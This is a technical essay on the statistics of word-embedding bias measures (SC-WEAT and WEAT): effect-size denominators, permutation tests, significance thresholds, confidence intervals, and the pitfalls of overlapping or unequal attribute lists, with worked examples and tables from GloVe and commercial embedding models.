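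These results make a good case for dividing by a standard deviation, but most of them don't show which one to use, since a pooled standard deviation also grows when a person responds slowly and erratically. Only a footnote compares the two, reporting without figures that D was consistently superior to d in numerous analyses. D and d rank participants in the same order when the two tasks have equal numbers of trials, so the advantage probably comes from D shrinking extreme scores, which would otherwise dominate averages and correlations. That might be a reason to prefer the inclusive version for embeddings too, at least for regressions. But this support is weaker than it looks, because the tests evaluated the measures against people's stated preferences and response speed, which words don't have.

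D has also drawn a criticism that applies to SC-WEAT. According to *Implications of the Implicit Association Test D-Transformation for Psychological Assessment* (2015), everyone gets an extreme D score unless the data contain a fair amount of random noise. For example, if a participant always takes exactly 700 milliseconds in one task and 701 in the other, D is 2 or −2, because this trivial difference is the only source of variation. Similarly, a target with a cosine of 0.251 with every female word and 0.250 with every male word has an SC-WEAT score of 2. Cohen's d is infinite in this case because its denominator is zero. The remedy is to report the association difference alongside either score.

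In an embedding, the variation within a list is only partly noise. A target can be closer to "hers" than to "daughter", or the reverse, because the two words differ in meaning.

### What the software does

In the two R packages, the choice of denominator arises only for the four-list test, and their manuals take opposite views of Cohen's d.

PsychWordVec uses the inclusive standard deviation by default, and its manual calls this "highly suggested". Users can switch to the pooled standard deviation, but the manual advises against it because it may overestimate the effect size, especially with only a few target words that have small variances.

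That warning is only partly right. The pooled version does give a larger number whenever the two averages are clearly apart, but this is an overestimate only if the smaller number is the true value. Under Cohen's definition of d, 3.31 is correct for the worked example and 1.74 would be an underestimate. The warning is sound for short lists. If the words are a sample from a larger population, the spread within sets of only a few words is a poor guide to the spread in the population, and it can be close to zero by chance. Because the difference between the averages is divided by this spread, an accidentally small spread inflates d. McGrath and Meyer give an approximate correction for the average bias, which multiplies the N − 2 version by (N − 3)/(N − 2.25). This lowers d by 5% with sixteen words, from 3.31 to 3.13, and by 43% with four. The first example in the PsychWordVec manual has just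 four target words, "king" and "King" against "queen" and "Queen", so the pooled version would be close to meaningless there. The inclusive version would stay below 2, but with so few words it would also be a poor measure of strength.

*Speedy Word Embedding Association Test and Extras Using R* (Chan, 2023), the manual of the package sweater, states instead that users can interpret the standardized WEAT effect size in the same way as Cohen's d. The June 2026 build of the manual still includes this statement. It does little harm for small effects but is badly misleading for an effect size of 1.8, since the matching Cohen's d is above 4. Whether it is true also depends on the length of the lists, because sweater switches to the pooled standard deviation when the target lists are unequal. If the association differences of sixteen target words were spread like the cosines in the worked example,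 adding one exactly average word to one of the lists would roughly double the effect size. Chan acknowledges only that the adjustment for unequal lists works poorly when the lists are short.

The manual makes the comparison with Cohen's d for the four-list test, not the single-target function, but a user who runs both could easily assume it applies to both. For the single-target score, the conversion formula given earlier is the safer way to obtain Cohen's d.

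Chan's package can also convert the WEAT effect size to a correlation, which is useful because a correlation has well-known limits and a clear meaning. The manual calls the result a biserial correlation in one place and Pearson's correlation in another. The right one here is the point-biserial correlation, a type of Pearson correlation, because each word is on one list or the other and the division doesn't reflect an underlying continuous variable. The manual does not give the conversion formula. When the lists are the same length and the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by N, the correlation is half the inclusive score, so a score of 1.74 becomes 0.87. The standard formula for converting Cohen's d to r assumes a pooled standard deviation, so it would give 0.66 for the same score, and only 0.71 for a score of 2.

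### Benchmarks for people and scores for words

Changing the denominator has only a modest effect on the effect-size labels. If "large" required a Cohen's d of at least 0.80, the cut-off for an SC-WEAT score with sixteen attribute words (dividing by N) would drop from 0.80 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the divisor used for d. Among the 100,000 most frequent words in GloVe, Caliskan and colleagues found 25,742 with scores above 0.80 or below −0.80. Judging by how their counts fall at higher scores, the lower cut-off would add at most about four thousand words. The more serious question is whether thresholds from research on people are meaningful for words.

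Cohen's labels get whatever meaning they have from the typical size of effects in a field and the natural variation among the people it studies. SC-WEAT's denominator measures variation among attribute words, not people. A score therefore can't show that an association is large compared with the differences between people, which is what a psychologist would understand by a large d.

Even the IAT's D score has no agreed cutoffs for labels such as "moderate" and "strong". *The importance of disability representation to address implicit bias in the workplace* classes D as slight above 0.15, moderate above 0.35 and strong above 0.65. *The numerology of gender*, a study of whether people associate even numbers with femininity, applies Cohen's cutoffs of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 to the same score, so a D of 0.70 would be strong by the first scheme and moderate by the second. The average D in the study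 of numbers was 0.22, just above Cohen's cutoff for a small effect. To measure how far the group as a whole departs from zero, one would divide that average by the standard deviation across participants, 0.53, which gives 0.42, a nearly medium effect. The two figures differ because D is scaled by how much each person's response times vary, while the 0.42 is scaled by how much D varies between people.

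Typical effect sizes are easier to determine for embeddings than in psychology, because anyone can score the whole vocabulary. The table adds up the male and female associations that Caliskan and colleagues counted in GloVe.

| Most frequent words | Beyond 0.20 | Beyond 0.50 | Beyond 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 39% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 78% | 48% | 26% |

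Most English words in this embedding thus have at least a "small" association with gender. A "large" association is unusual among the thousand most common words, but a quarter of the hundred thousand most common words have one. Chance explains part of this. If a target's sixteen cosines were independent draws from the same normal distribution, its score would fall beyond 0.20 about 70% of the time and beyond 0.80 about 12% of the time. These percentages are only a rough guide because real attribute words are related to one another, but they suggest that a score of 0.20 from two lists of eight words carries almost no information.

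Caliskan and colleagues hedge, writing that the associations can be interpreted "roughly in comparison to" statistics such as Cohen's d. That is fair arithmetically, at least below 0.8. But comparing a word with the rest of its vocabulary is more informative than calling its association large. For example, "scientist" has an effect size of 0.80 towards men, and about a quarter of the 100,000 most frequent words in GloVe have a stronger association with gender.

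## How significance is tested and how precise the score is

Even a target with no real link to gender will lie slightly closer to one list than to the other, because the words on each list differ among themselves. Caliskan and colleagues therefore compute a p-value along with the SC-WEAT score. It estimates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if the words were divided between the lists at random. With the usual eight words per list, only strong associations are statistically significant, and even a score of 0.80, which is "large" by Cohen's benchmark, is too low.

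### Reshuffling the attribute words

A permutation test for one target pools the cosines between the target and the words in both lists. It then divides these cosines into two sets of the original sizes in every possible way, each time subtracting one set's average from the other's. The p-value is the share of divisions whose difference is at least as large as the one between the real lists.

In the invented two-dimensional embedding, "nurse" has cosines of 0.97 with "woman", 0.80 with "she", 0.86 with "man" and 0.60 with "he". These four words can be divided into a first pair and a second pair in six ways.

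| Words in A | Words in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| woman, man | she, he | 0.22 |
| woman, she (the real lists) | man, he | 0.15 |
| she, man | woman, he | 0.05 |
| woman, he | she, man | −0.05 |
| man, he | woman, she | −0.15 |
| she, he | woman, man | −0.22 |

Two of the six differences are 0.15 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.33. Four of the six are at least that far from zero in either direction, so the two-sided p-value is 0.67. Lists this short cannot give a significant result. A two-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least four words per list, and four words allow 70 divisions.

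Sixteen words can be divided into two lists of eight in 12,870 ways. In the worked example with a score of 1.74, every A cosine is higher than every B cosine, so no other division gives as large a difference. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/12,870, or 0.00008, and the two-sided one is 0.00016. These are the smallest p-values possible with eight words per list. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues used all the divisions in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2023). With 25 words per list there are about 126 trillion divisions, so a program has to draw a random sample of them.

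Programs differ in whether they count divisions that tie with the real one. The four-list formula of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues counts only divisions with a strictly larger difference, which would give the worked example a p-value of exactly zero. Counting the real division as one of the possibilities avoids a p-value of zero.

A one-sided test also needs care when the score is negative. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), which applies the four-list test to several languages, treats a negative effect size with a one-sided p-value above 0.95 as a significant association in the opposite direction. The PsychWordVec manual recommends the two-sided test because it is more conservative. A two-sided test also suits SC-WEAT, since a researcher who scores thousands of words rarely predicts a direction for each.

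### What the null hypothesis says

The null hypothesis for one target is that its cosines are exchangeable between the two lists, meaning that every set of eight among the sixteen values was equally likely to belong to A. This is a slightly stronger claim than that the lists have equal averages, because lists with equal averages could still differ in spread. *PERMUTOOLS* (2024), which describes a software package for such tests, notes that they are relatively insensitive to unequal variances when the samples are the same size. This is a practical reason to keep the lists the same length.

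Words such as "she" aren't assigned to the female list at random, so researchers usually interpret "chance" as chance in the choice of words. They treat the eight female words as a sample from all the words that could have stood for women, and the male words likewise. A small p-value then suggests that another choice of words would probably have given a difference in the same direction, but it doesn't show that another body of text would have.

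WEFAT instead tested the null hypothesis that the scores of a whole set of targets are unrelated to a real-world fact about them. Its regression therefore gave one p-value for all fifty occupations and none for individual occupations such as "nurse". The regression can be significant even if every individual score is too imprecise to interpret.

The significance test for the four-list WEAT randomly redistributes the target words between their two lists and keeps the attribute words in place. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give this procedure in their formula, although their text describes a random permutation of the attribute words. For flowers and insects, the test checks whether a random division of the fifty names would differ as much in pleasantness as the real one. With a single target there is nothing to redistribute, and flipping the sign of its association difference, as PsychWordVec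 does, is no substitute.

### What eight words can detect

If a target's cosines are independent and roughly normally distributed, the permutation test gives nearly the same answer as an ordinary t-test. Because the score is twice the point-biserial correlation when the lists are equal, it converts directly to the t statistic. For N attribute words in total, and with the standard deviation calculated by dividing by N,

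$$t = \frac{ES\,\sqrt{N - 2}}{\sqrt{4 - ES^2}} \qquad\qquad ES_{\text{needed}} = \frac{2\,t_{\text{crit}}}{\sqrt{t_{\text{crit}}^2 + N - 2}}$$

where t_crit is the value that t must exceed for significance. For sixteen words and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, t_crit is 2.145, which gives a score of 0.99.

| Words per list | Score needed, two-sided p < 0.05 | Score needed, one-sided p < 0.05 | Unrelated targets scoring beyond ±0.80 |
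|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.24 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 12% |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 2% |
| 25 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.4% |

A score of 0.80 from two lists of eight words each has a two-sided p-value of 0.12, so about one in eight unrelated targets would score at least that far from zero. If the score of 0.80 for "scientist" in GloVe came from the usual gender lists, it is not significant even with a one-sided test. Sixteen words are too few to determine whether "scientist" is neutral, so this result is not evidence that it is.

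The same score would become significant with thirteen words per list. A score of 0.50 would need about 32 words per list, and a score of 0.20 about 190, which is more gendered words than most researchers could list without changing the concept. "Small" associations therefore can't reach significance in the test as people normally run it.

A target whose true association is exactly at the significance threshold will fall short of it about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant two-sided result with eight words per list, the true Cohen's d has to be about 1.5, which corresponds to an SC-WEAT score of 1.2.

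These figures assume that the cosines are independent, but in real word lists they are not. Only 7% of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe have gender scores beyond 0.80, compared with the 12% expected if the cosines were independent. This is probably because "he" and "she" appear in similar contexts, so their cosines with a target rise and fall together, which keeps the two averages close. For matched lists like these, the true threshold may be lower than 0.99.

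### Why the p-value adds little to the score

An SC-WEAT study normally uses the same number of attribute words for every target, so the p-value is little more than the score on another scale. Caliskan and colleagues mention that the two are highly correlated. In general, though, a p-value does not indicate the strength of an effect, as *PERMUTOOLS* states, because a weak effect in a huge sample can have a tiny p-value.

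Reshuffling moves cosines between the two sets without changing their values, so the inclusive standard deviation is the same in every division. The permutation test therefore gives the same p-value whether it compares differences in means or SC-WEAT scores. The t-test formula gives equal scores the same p-value, whatever the target, and the permutation p-value differs from it only to the extent that the cosines depart from a normal distribution.

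The p-value and the score stop moving together mainly at the top of the scale. Once every A cosine exceeds every B cosine, the p-value is at its minimum, but the score can still rise from about 1.6 towards 2 as the gap between the two lists' cosines widens.

This redundancy makes some selection rules less meaningful than they look. To find groups of gendered words, Caliskan and colleagues kept words with a score of at least 0.50 in either direction and a p-value below 0.05. With eight words per list, the p-value condition already requires a score of roughly 0.85 for a one-sided test or 0.99 for a two-sided test, so the 0.50 threshold excludes almost no additional words. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* treats the p-value of the four-list WEAT as a relative measure rather than a separate test, with values closer to 0.5 suggesting a weaker stereotype.

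### Scanning a whole vocabulary

At a threshold of 0.05, one unrelated target in twenty passes by chance, or about 5,000 in a scan of 100,000 unrelated words. Caliskan and colleagues collected the 1,000 most frequent words in each direction that met their two conditions, and they describe no correction for the number of tests. Fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 most frequent GloVe words have a female score above 0.80, so they must have searched beyond those 10,000 for female words. Under the independence assumption, 10,000 unrelated words would produce 250 false female associations with a two-sided test, or 500 with a one-sided test.

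The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With eight-word lists, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.00016, so no target word can pass if the scan includes more than 321 words, however strong its association.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, instead of trying to prevent even one. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and declares that result and all those before it significant. In a scan of 100,000 words with eight-word lists, at least 311 words would have to pass together for any to pass.

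On a much smaller scale, Valentini and colleagues scored androgynous first names against the usual gender lists, using word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, only the highest score differed significantly from zero, even at the 0.10 level. People give many of these names mostly to girls or mostly to boys, so the result probably reflects the low statistical power of a test with sixteen words more than an absence of gender associations.

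Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove the errors that targets share because they are all scored against the same attribute lists. If the choice of attribute words happens to tilt g, the direction from the average B word to the average A word, slightly, the score of every target that points along the tilt shifts too. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so their scores have similar errors.

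Caliskan and colleagues sorted their selected words into topics, such as cooking on the female side and religion on the male side. A single quirk of the gendered word lists could produce the associations for every word in a topic, so dozens of words in one topic may not be independent evidence. For example, the religious words might score as male partly because the male list includes "son", a common word in Christian writing. Repeating the scan with different gendered words would be a better check than a smaller p-value.

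*What are the biases in my word embedding?* proposes a null hypothesis designed for large searches. Its algorithm groups first names, finds the words most associated with each group and tests whether chance alignment between names and words could explain these associations. To simulate chance, it applies a random rotation to all the name vectors and leaves the other word vectors unchanged. The rotation preserves the angles among the names, so similar names remain similar, but it destroys any real alignment with the words. The algorithm repeats the search after each of 10,000 rotations to account for having selected the strongest associations. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

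This handles shared errors better than reshuffling words one at a time. But its null hypothesis is that names and words have no particular alignment, which is different from a target being equally close to two chosen lists.

### Intervals from resampling the attribute words

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large or small the association could plausibly be. Under the same normal assumption as before, a score of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.3 with eight words per list, and from about 0.3 to 1.2 with 25. The score of 1.74 in the worked example has an interval from about 1.3 to 1.85, which extends further below the score than above it because scores cannot exceed 2.

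The bootstrap produces an interval without assuming a normal distribution. For each list separately, a program draws eight words at random from its eight, putting each word back after drawing it, so some words appear more than once and others not at all. It then recomputes the score and repeats the process many times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores, and the standard error is the standard deviation of all the scores. Valentini and colleagues used 2,000 repetitions.

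Each bootstrap resample of an eight-word list leaves out about a third of the words on average and repeats others. The repeats reduce the spread within the lists, which tends to push SC-WEAT scores away from zero, so bootstrap intervals for short lists are somewhat suspect. The standard errors can still be useful. Valentini and colleagues correlated the gender scores of occupations with the percentage of women in each. Giving less weight to imprecise scores raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.83 for GloVe vectors trained on film and television subtitles, but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.67 for vectors trained on Wikipedia.

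### Uncertainty from the text

Resampling the lists treats every vector as exactly known. Two targets with the same sixteen cosines get the same interval, even if one occurs a million times in the text and the other fifty times. The rare word's vector is based on much less evidence.

Valentini and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the vectors. They count how often a target appears near words from each list, and compare the two rates. The logarithm of their ratio is close to a log odds ratio, for which statisticians have a standard error. When the target accounts for only a small part of the text around either list, the error is approximately

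$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}}$$

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of times the target appears near words from A and from B. Suppose the lists are equally common and a word appears 40 times near female words and 20 times near male ones. The ratio is 2, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.4. With 400 and 200 appearances, the ratio is still 2, but the interval narrows to between 1.7 and 2.4.

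In Wikipedia, "nurse" is 3.7 times as likely to appear near the female words as near the male ones. Most of the androgynous names that failed the permutation test had significant odds ratios. The two results can differ because the permutation test checks whether the difference would hold for other gendered words, while the odds ratio checks whether it could be due to chance in the counts for these particular words. In a text of more than a billion words, chance has little effect on the counts for a fairly common name. The odds ratio also works when each list has only one word, where a permutation test is useless.

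A confidence interval for the odds ratio cannot be used as one for SC-WEAT, because the odds ratio measures only direct co-occurrence, while two words can have similar vectors without appearing together if they appear near the same other words. In the subtitles, "evil" was associated with men by the odds ratio but with women by an embedding-based score. Rare words are also hard to test. "Nurture" had a significant gender association in Wikipedia, but its rarer synonym "nourish" did not. A researcher who had tested only "nourish" could not have told whether the association was absent or the data too sparse.

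*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) presents GloVe-V, a method for estimating how uncertainty in the co-occurrence counts affects each word's vector. GloVe chooses a word's vector to predict the logarithms of its co-occurrence counts. If the vectors that represent the surrounding words are held fixed, this is a weighted regression, and the size of the prediction errors can be used to estimate how precisely the counts determine the word's vector. Researchers can then draw many plausible versions of each vector and recompute any score from them. The method can be used for SC-WEAT, though the paper demonstrates it on other measures.

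One study trained GloVe on American texts from 1900 to 1999. The four-list effect size was largest for men's and women's names with career and family words. It was significantly larger than the effect size for gender with maths and arts (p < 0.001), but not significantly larger than the effect size for gender with science and arts (p = 0.11). Rankings of association strength therefore need the same caution as the scores.

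GloVe-V works only for GloVe vectors and requires the original co-occurrence counts, which people who download pretrained vectors usually lack. A word must also co-occur with more distinct words than its vector has dimensions. In a corpus of *New York Times* articles, only 36% of words met that condition with 300 dimensions, compared with 96% with 50 dimensions.

The method also treats the set of documents as fixed. Researchers can test the effect of that choice by resampling whole documents and retraining the embedding each time, which takes a lot of computation. The resulting estimate of uncertainty can be smaller or larger than the method's. A rare word looks stable under resampling if many documents use it in the same way, even though its counts are sparse, while a common word looks unstable if it is concentrated in a few documents. Training also adds variation because it starts from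 random numbers. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* examines how consistent bias scores are across random starts, scoring rules and word choices.

### A Bayesian model of the cosines

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argue that single bias scores and their p-values create false confidence. They mainly criticize the four-list WEAT, which averages each word's cosines and then treats the averages as raw data, discarding the variation among the individual cosines. They simulated two groups of eight targets whose cosines all came from the same normal distribution, and picked out an unusual case with an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. They report that 38% of such simulations gave an effect size at least as extreme.

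That percentage can't be right for WEAT's published formula. Sixteen independent association differences behave like the sixteen cosines in SC-WEAT, so the conversion to t applies, and an effect size beyond 1.27 should occur in less than 1% of simulations. The permutation test is sound under the conditions they simulated. Their objection to averaging is also weaker against SC-WEAT, whose denominator uses the individual cosines. They make a stronger case that researchers use short lists and rarely include neutral words for comparison.

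Their alternative is to model every cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between a word such as "she" and an attribute word. Each word has four average distances: to attributes from its own stereotype, to attributes from a different stereotype, to neutral words about people and to other neutral words. The first average minus the second is the association difference with its sign reversed, so the model contains an unstandardised SC-WEAT for each word.

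The model is hierarchical, meaning that it estimates averages for individual words and for the whole group together. When a word has few attributes, the model moves its estimate towards the group's average, which protects against reading too much into a short list. The starting assumption, set before the data are used, is that group averages lie around a distance of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The model combines this assumption with the observed distances to give a range of probable values for each average.

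The model gave wide ranges when applied to vectors trained on Google News, web pages and Reddit. Words for religions were not systematically closer to their own stereotypes than to those of other religions in any of the three. In the Reddit vectors, gendered words were at a distance of about 0.6 from both male and female stereotypes and about 0.9 from neutral words. The model mostly found a general closeness to words about gender roles there, which SC-WEAT cancels out. The only individual words that showed a noticeable difference were gendered words, and some of those were slightly closer to the opposite stereotype.

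## What happens when attribute sets overlap or differ

The calculations so far assumed two attribute lists of equal length that share no words and whose words vary independently. Real lists rarely meet all these conditions. Shared words lower the maximum effect size, unequal lengths raise it, and differences in word frequency can produce an association that has no basis in the text.

### Words on both lists

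Suppose a researcher compares words for women with words for young people and puts "girl" on both lists. Its cosine with the target adds the same amount to both averages, so it cancels in the association difference. But it remains in the standard deviation, and the score shrinks. The formula takes the standard deviation over A ∪ B, which includes a shared word once, but a program that concatenates the two lists includes it twice.

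The highest possible score falls as a result. Take two lists of eight words with two words in common. The target scores highest if its cosines with the six words found only in A all lie the same distance h above a midpoint, its cosines with the six found only in B lie h below it, and the shared words lie exactly on it. The average for A is then 0.75h above the midpoint and the average for B 0.75h below, a difference of 1.5h. If the shared words count twice, twelve of sixteen cosines are at distance h, the standard deviation is √(12/16) h = 0.87h, and the score is 1.73. If they count once, twelve of fourteen are at that distance, and the score is 1.62. For lists of n words with k in common, the limits are

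$$2\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{n}} \;\text{ (counted twice)} \qquad\qquad \frac{\sqrt{2(n-k)(2n-k)}}{n} \;\text{ (counted once)}$$

| Shared words, out of 8 per list | Highest score, counted twice | Highest score, counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.22 |

The loss can be much larger for a particular target. In the worked example with a score of 1.74, suppose the researcher adds the same two words to both lists, and the target has a cosine of 0.45 with each, far from the average of 0.25 for the other sixteen words. The association difference falls from 0.10 to 0.08 because each list now has ten words. The added cosines also increase the standard deviation, so the score falls to 0.84 if the program counts the added words twice and to 0.96 if it counts them once.

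Shared words also invalidate the permutation test, which treats every division of the cosines as equally likely. The real lists always have one copy of a shared word on each side, but a random division often puts both copies on the same side, where they no longer cancel. The random differences therefore vary too much, and the real difference looks less unusual than it is. In the example, the two-sided p-value rises from 0.00016 to about 0.07. Keeping the shared words in place and reshuffling only the other sixteen words gives 0.00016 again.

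Deleting shared words from both lists is simpler and solves both problems. Words that overlap only in part are harder to handle. The race lists that Chuthamsatid and colleagues used have "American" on the White list and "African-American" on the Black list. An embedding model that builds a compound's vector from its parts will probably give these two words similar vectors, so their contributions mostly cancel and the White–Black score depends largely on the other words.

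### Several forms of one word

The standard male list contains "he", "him" and "his", and the standard female list contains "she", "her" and "hers". A target word close to one of these pronouns is usually close to the others in the same list, so three pronouns provide little more information than one.

As a rough approximation, suppose the three pronouns on an eight-word list rise and fall together exactly, while the other five words vary independently. The error variance of the list's average is then (5 × 1² + 3²)/8², or 14/64 of the variance of a single word. The average is therefore only as precise as one of about 4.6 independent words. With that many words per list, a score would need to reach about 1.3 rather than 0.99 for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The pronouns also make up three-eighths of each average, so the test depends heavily on how people use pronouns.

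Dependence between the lists, such as between "he" and "she", instead lowers the true threshold. It isn't obvious which effect is larger for a given target.

A different permutation test can account for both. The researcher pairs the words ("woman" with "man", "she" with "he" and so on), subtracts the male cosine from the female one in each pair, and randomly flips the signs of these differences, always flipping the three pronoun pairs together. The eight pairs therefore form six independent blocks with 64 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.03, only a little below the usual 0.05 threshold. Correcting the score itself is simpler. The researcher averages the pronouns' cosines on each list and counts the average as one entry.

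### Targets on their own attribute lists

When a researcher scores a whole vocabulary, some of the targets are attribute words themselves. Chuthamsatid and colleagues added their attribute words to the 100,000 words they scored to check accuracy. A word such as "woman" has a cosine of 1 with itself, far higher than with any other word.

Suppose "woman" has the same cosine, c, with the other fifteen words on the two lists. Apart from its own presence on the female list, it has no association with gender. The difference between the averages is (1 − c)/8, the standard deviation is (1 − c)√15/16, and c drops out of the ratio:

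$$ES = \frac{1/8}{\sqrt{15}/16} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{15}} = 0.52$$

Software that divides by N − 1 gives exactly 0.50, which is "medium" by Cohen's benchmarks. With 25 words per list, the figure is 0.29.

Self-matching can also hide a real association. If the target in the worked example were one of the A words, one of its cosines would rise from 0.30 to 1, and its score would drop from 1.74 to 0.98 because a single extreme value inflates the standard deviation. An attribute word's score, whether high or moderate, is therefore poor evidence of whether the test is accurate. A program should leave a target out of its own list. The lists then have seven and eight words, which barely changes the maximum score.

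### Lists of different lengths

If A makes up a share p of the attribute words and B a share q, the highest possible score is 1/√(pq). This follows from the conversion formula for Cohen's d, and from a lemma that Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove for the four-list test in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*. The lemma limits how many standard deviations the average of some of the values can lie from the average of all of them. Equal lists give a limit of 2. With 8 words in one list and 32 in the other, p is 0.2 and q is 0.8, so the limit is 2.5.

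Making one list four times as long as the other hardly changes the score for a weak association. With a Cohen's d of 0.5, the score rounds to 0.49 in both cases. At the worked example's d of 3.54, the score would rise from 1.74 to 2.04 if the gap between the averages and the variation within each list stayed the same. A score of 0.80 corresponds to 16% of the variance in the cosines when the lists are equal in length, but to 10% when one is four times as long as the other.

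Extra words in one list do make the comparison more precise, but the gain is limited by the shorter list. Lengthening B from 8 words to 32 reduces the standard error of the association difference by about a fifth, and no number of additional B words could reduce it by more than 29%, because A still has only eight. The easiest remedy is to use lists of equal length. A researcher who wants to keep the longer list can repeatedly draw eight of its words at random and average the scores, or report Cohen's d, which doesn't depend on the lists' relative lengths.

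### Choosing words to get a result

With one word on each list and a standard deviation that divides by N, the effect size can only be 2 or −2 unless the cosines tie. The same is true of the four-list test with one target on each side. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* uses the four-list case to show how a researcher could produce almost any result. With "masculine" and "feminine" as attributes, "door" comes out as more male than "curtain", but with "man" and "woman" the result reverses. With "manly" and "womanly", "dog" comes out as more female than "cat", and the effect size is still 2 even though the underlying difference is 0.001.

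The paper describes such results as highly significant, with p-values of zero. These p-values are an artefact, because two target words can be divided in only two ways and the test counts only divisions with a strictly larger difference than the real one. As a result, p can only be 0 or 0.5. If the test also counted the real division, no result could be significant.

The reversals are real, and they can happen even with longer lists. Suppose a researcher has sixteen candidate words for each gender, and a neutral target's cosines with both groups follow the same bell curve. Choosing the eight female words closest to the target and the eight male words furthest from it would produce a score of about 1.6, close to the practical maximum. Few researchers would do this deliberately, but trying several plausible lists and keeping the one that gives the desired result has a milder version of the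 same effect. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the lists before calculating any scores and reporting the results for at least one alternative pair.

The choice of words matters even when nobody is looking for a particular result. *Anchoring race* (2026) compares sets of names for defining a race direction in an embedding. Sub-Saharan African and European names gave more stable directions than the other categories, and their embeddings correlated most strongly with people's ratings. American names generalised less well. A racial score based on American names may therefore depend too much on those particular names.

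### Equal differences, unequal scores

Two targets can have the same association difference but very different scores, even when both are scored with the same well-chosen pair of attribute lists. The first row below is the worked example. The second target has the same average cosines, but half its cosines in each list are 0.10 above that list's average and half are 0.10 below. All scores use the standard deviation calculated with division by N.

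| Average cosine with A | Average cosine with B | Standard deviation within each list | Association difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 1.74 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.66 |

The third target ranks last by association difference but scores well above the second because its cosines hardly vary within each list. The second target could be a word like "convent", which might be close to "sister" and far from "girl" for reasons that have little to do with women in general.

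Neither ranking is wrong, but when a study reports only scores, readers can't tell whether a word is strongly associated with a few attribute words or weakly associated with all of them. Reporting the association difference and the standard deviation within each list next to the score would solve this and add two columns.

### Comparing models and kinds of bias

Researchers often want to say that one embedding is more biased than another, or that an embedding contains more racial bias than gender bias. Schröder and colleagues set two conditions for a score that could support such comparisons. It should be comparable in magnitude, meaning that its maximum and minimum over all possible targets don't depend on the attribute lists. It should also be trustworthy, meaning that it takes its neutral value only when the target is equally similar to every group.

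The association difference is trustworthy but not comparable. It equals the target's cosine with g, the direction from the average B vector to the average A vector, multiplied by the length of g. Its largest possible value is therefore the length of g, which varies between models. Schröder and colleagues report this length for ten language models, using 25 pairs of gendered words, with values from 0.198 to 5.206. The algebra is sound, but 5.206 can't be right, because the averages of two sets of length-one vectors can't be more than 2 apart. Schröder and colleagues may not have scaled the vectors to length one, in which case the other nine figures are unreliable too.

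The effect size of the four-list WEAT, by contrast, runs from −2 to 2 whatever the attribute lists, but it can be zero even when individual targets have strong associations. If X and Y each contain one strongly male occupation and one neutral one, their averages are equal and the effect size is zero. Schröder and colleagues also scored stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a small language model. With a shorter selection of titles, the two groups were further apart, yet the effect size was lower.

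They don't analyse SC-WEAT, but it does better on their criteria than either of these measures. Its effect size is zero only when the two averages are equal. It can reach 2 for any two lists of equal length if no attribute vector is a weighted sum of the others. For example, when this condition holds for two lists of eight words in a 300-dimensional space, some vector has the same cosine with every A word and the opposite cosine with every B word.

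A fixed range from −2 to 2 does not by itself make SC-WEAT scores comparable. Schröder and colleagues present it only as a necessary condition for comparing scores, and the vector that reaches 2 need not belong to any word. The same difference in mean cosine can also produce different scores, depending on how much a target's cosines vary within each list. This variation differs between lists and between targets.

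A shared threshold can be misleading, as the scores calculated by Chuthamsatid and colleagues show. They applied the same cut-off of 0.80 to gender and to three racial comparisons. The table gives the total number of large associations in both directions among 100,000 words.

| Embedding model | Female–male | White–Black | White–Asian | Asian–Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE (Beijing Academy) | 25% | 53% | 5% | 58% |
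| OpenAI | 27% | 37% | 17% | 38% |
| Cohere | 32% | 38% | 11% | 42% |
| Google | 44% | 34% | 24% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 29% | 36% | 11% | 20% |

The White and Asian lists both consist mainly of nationalities, and a word such as "pasta" or "karate" will be much closer to one nationality than to the others on the same list. That variation enlarges the denominator and lowers the White–Asian scores, so the BGE results don't establish that the model contains a great deal of bias between White and Black people and almost none between White and Asian people. The lists also differ in length, with eight words for gender and ten for race. If all the cosines were independent, about 12% of words would pass the threshold for gender by chance, but only 8% for race. The BGE model's 5% for White–Asian associations is below even that 8%.

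Schröder and colleagues also require each attribute word to have a counterpart in the other group that differs from it only in group membership, as "he" does from "she". The race lists don't meet this requirement, because "Haitian" has no such counterpart on the White list.

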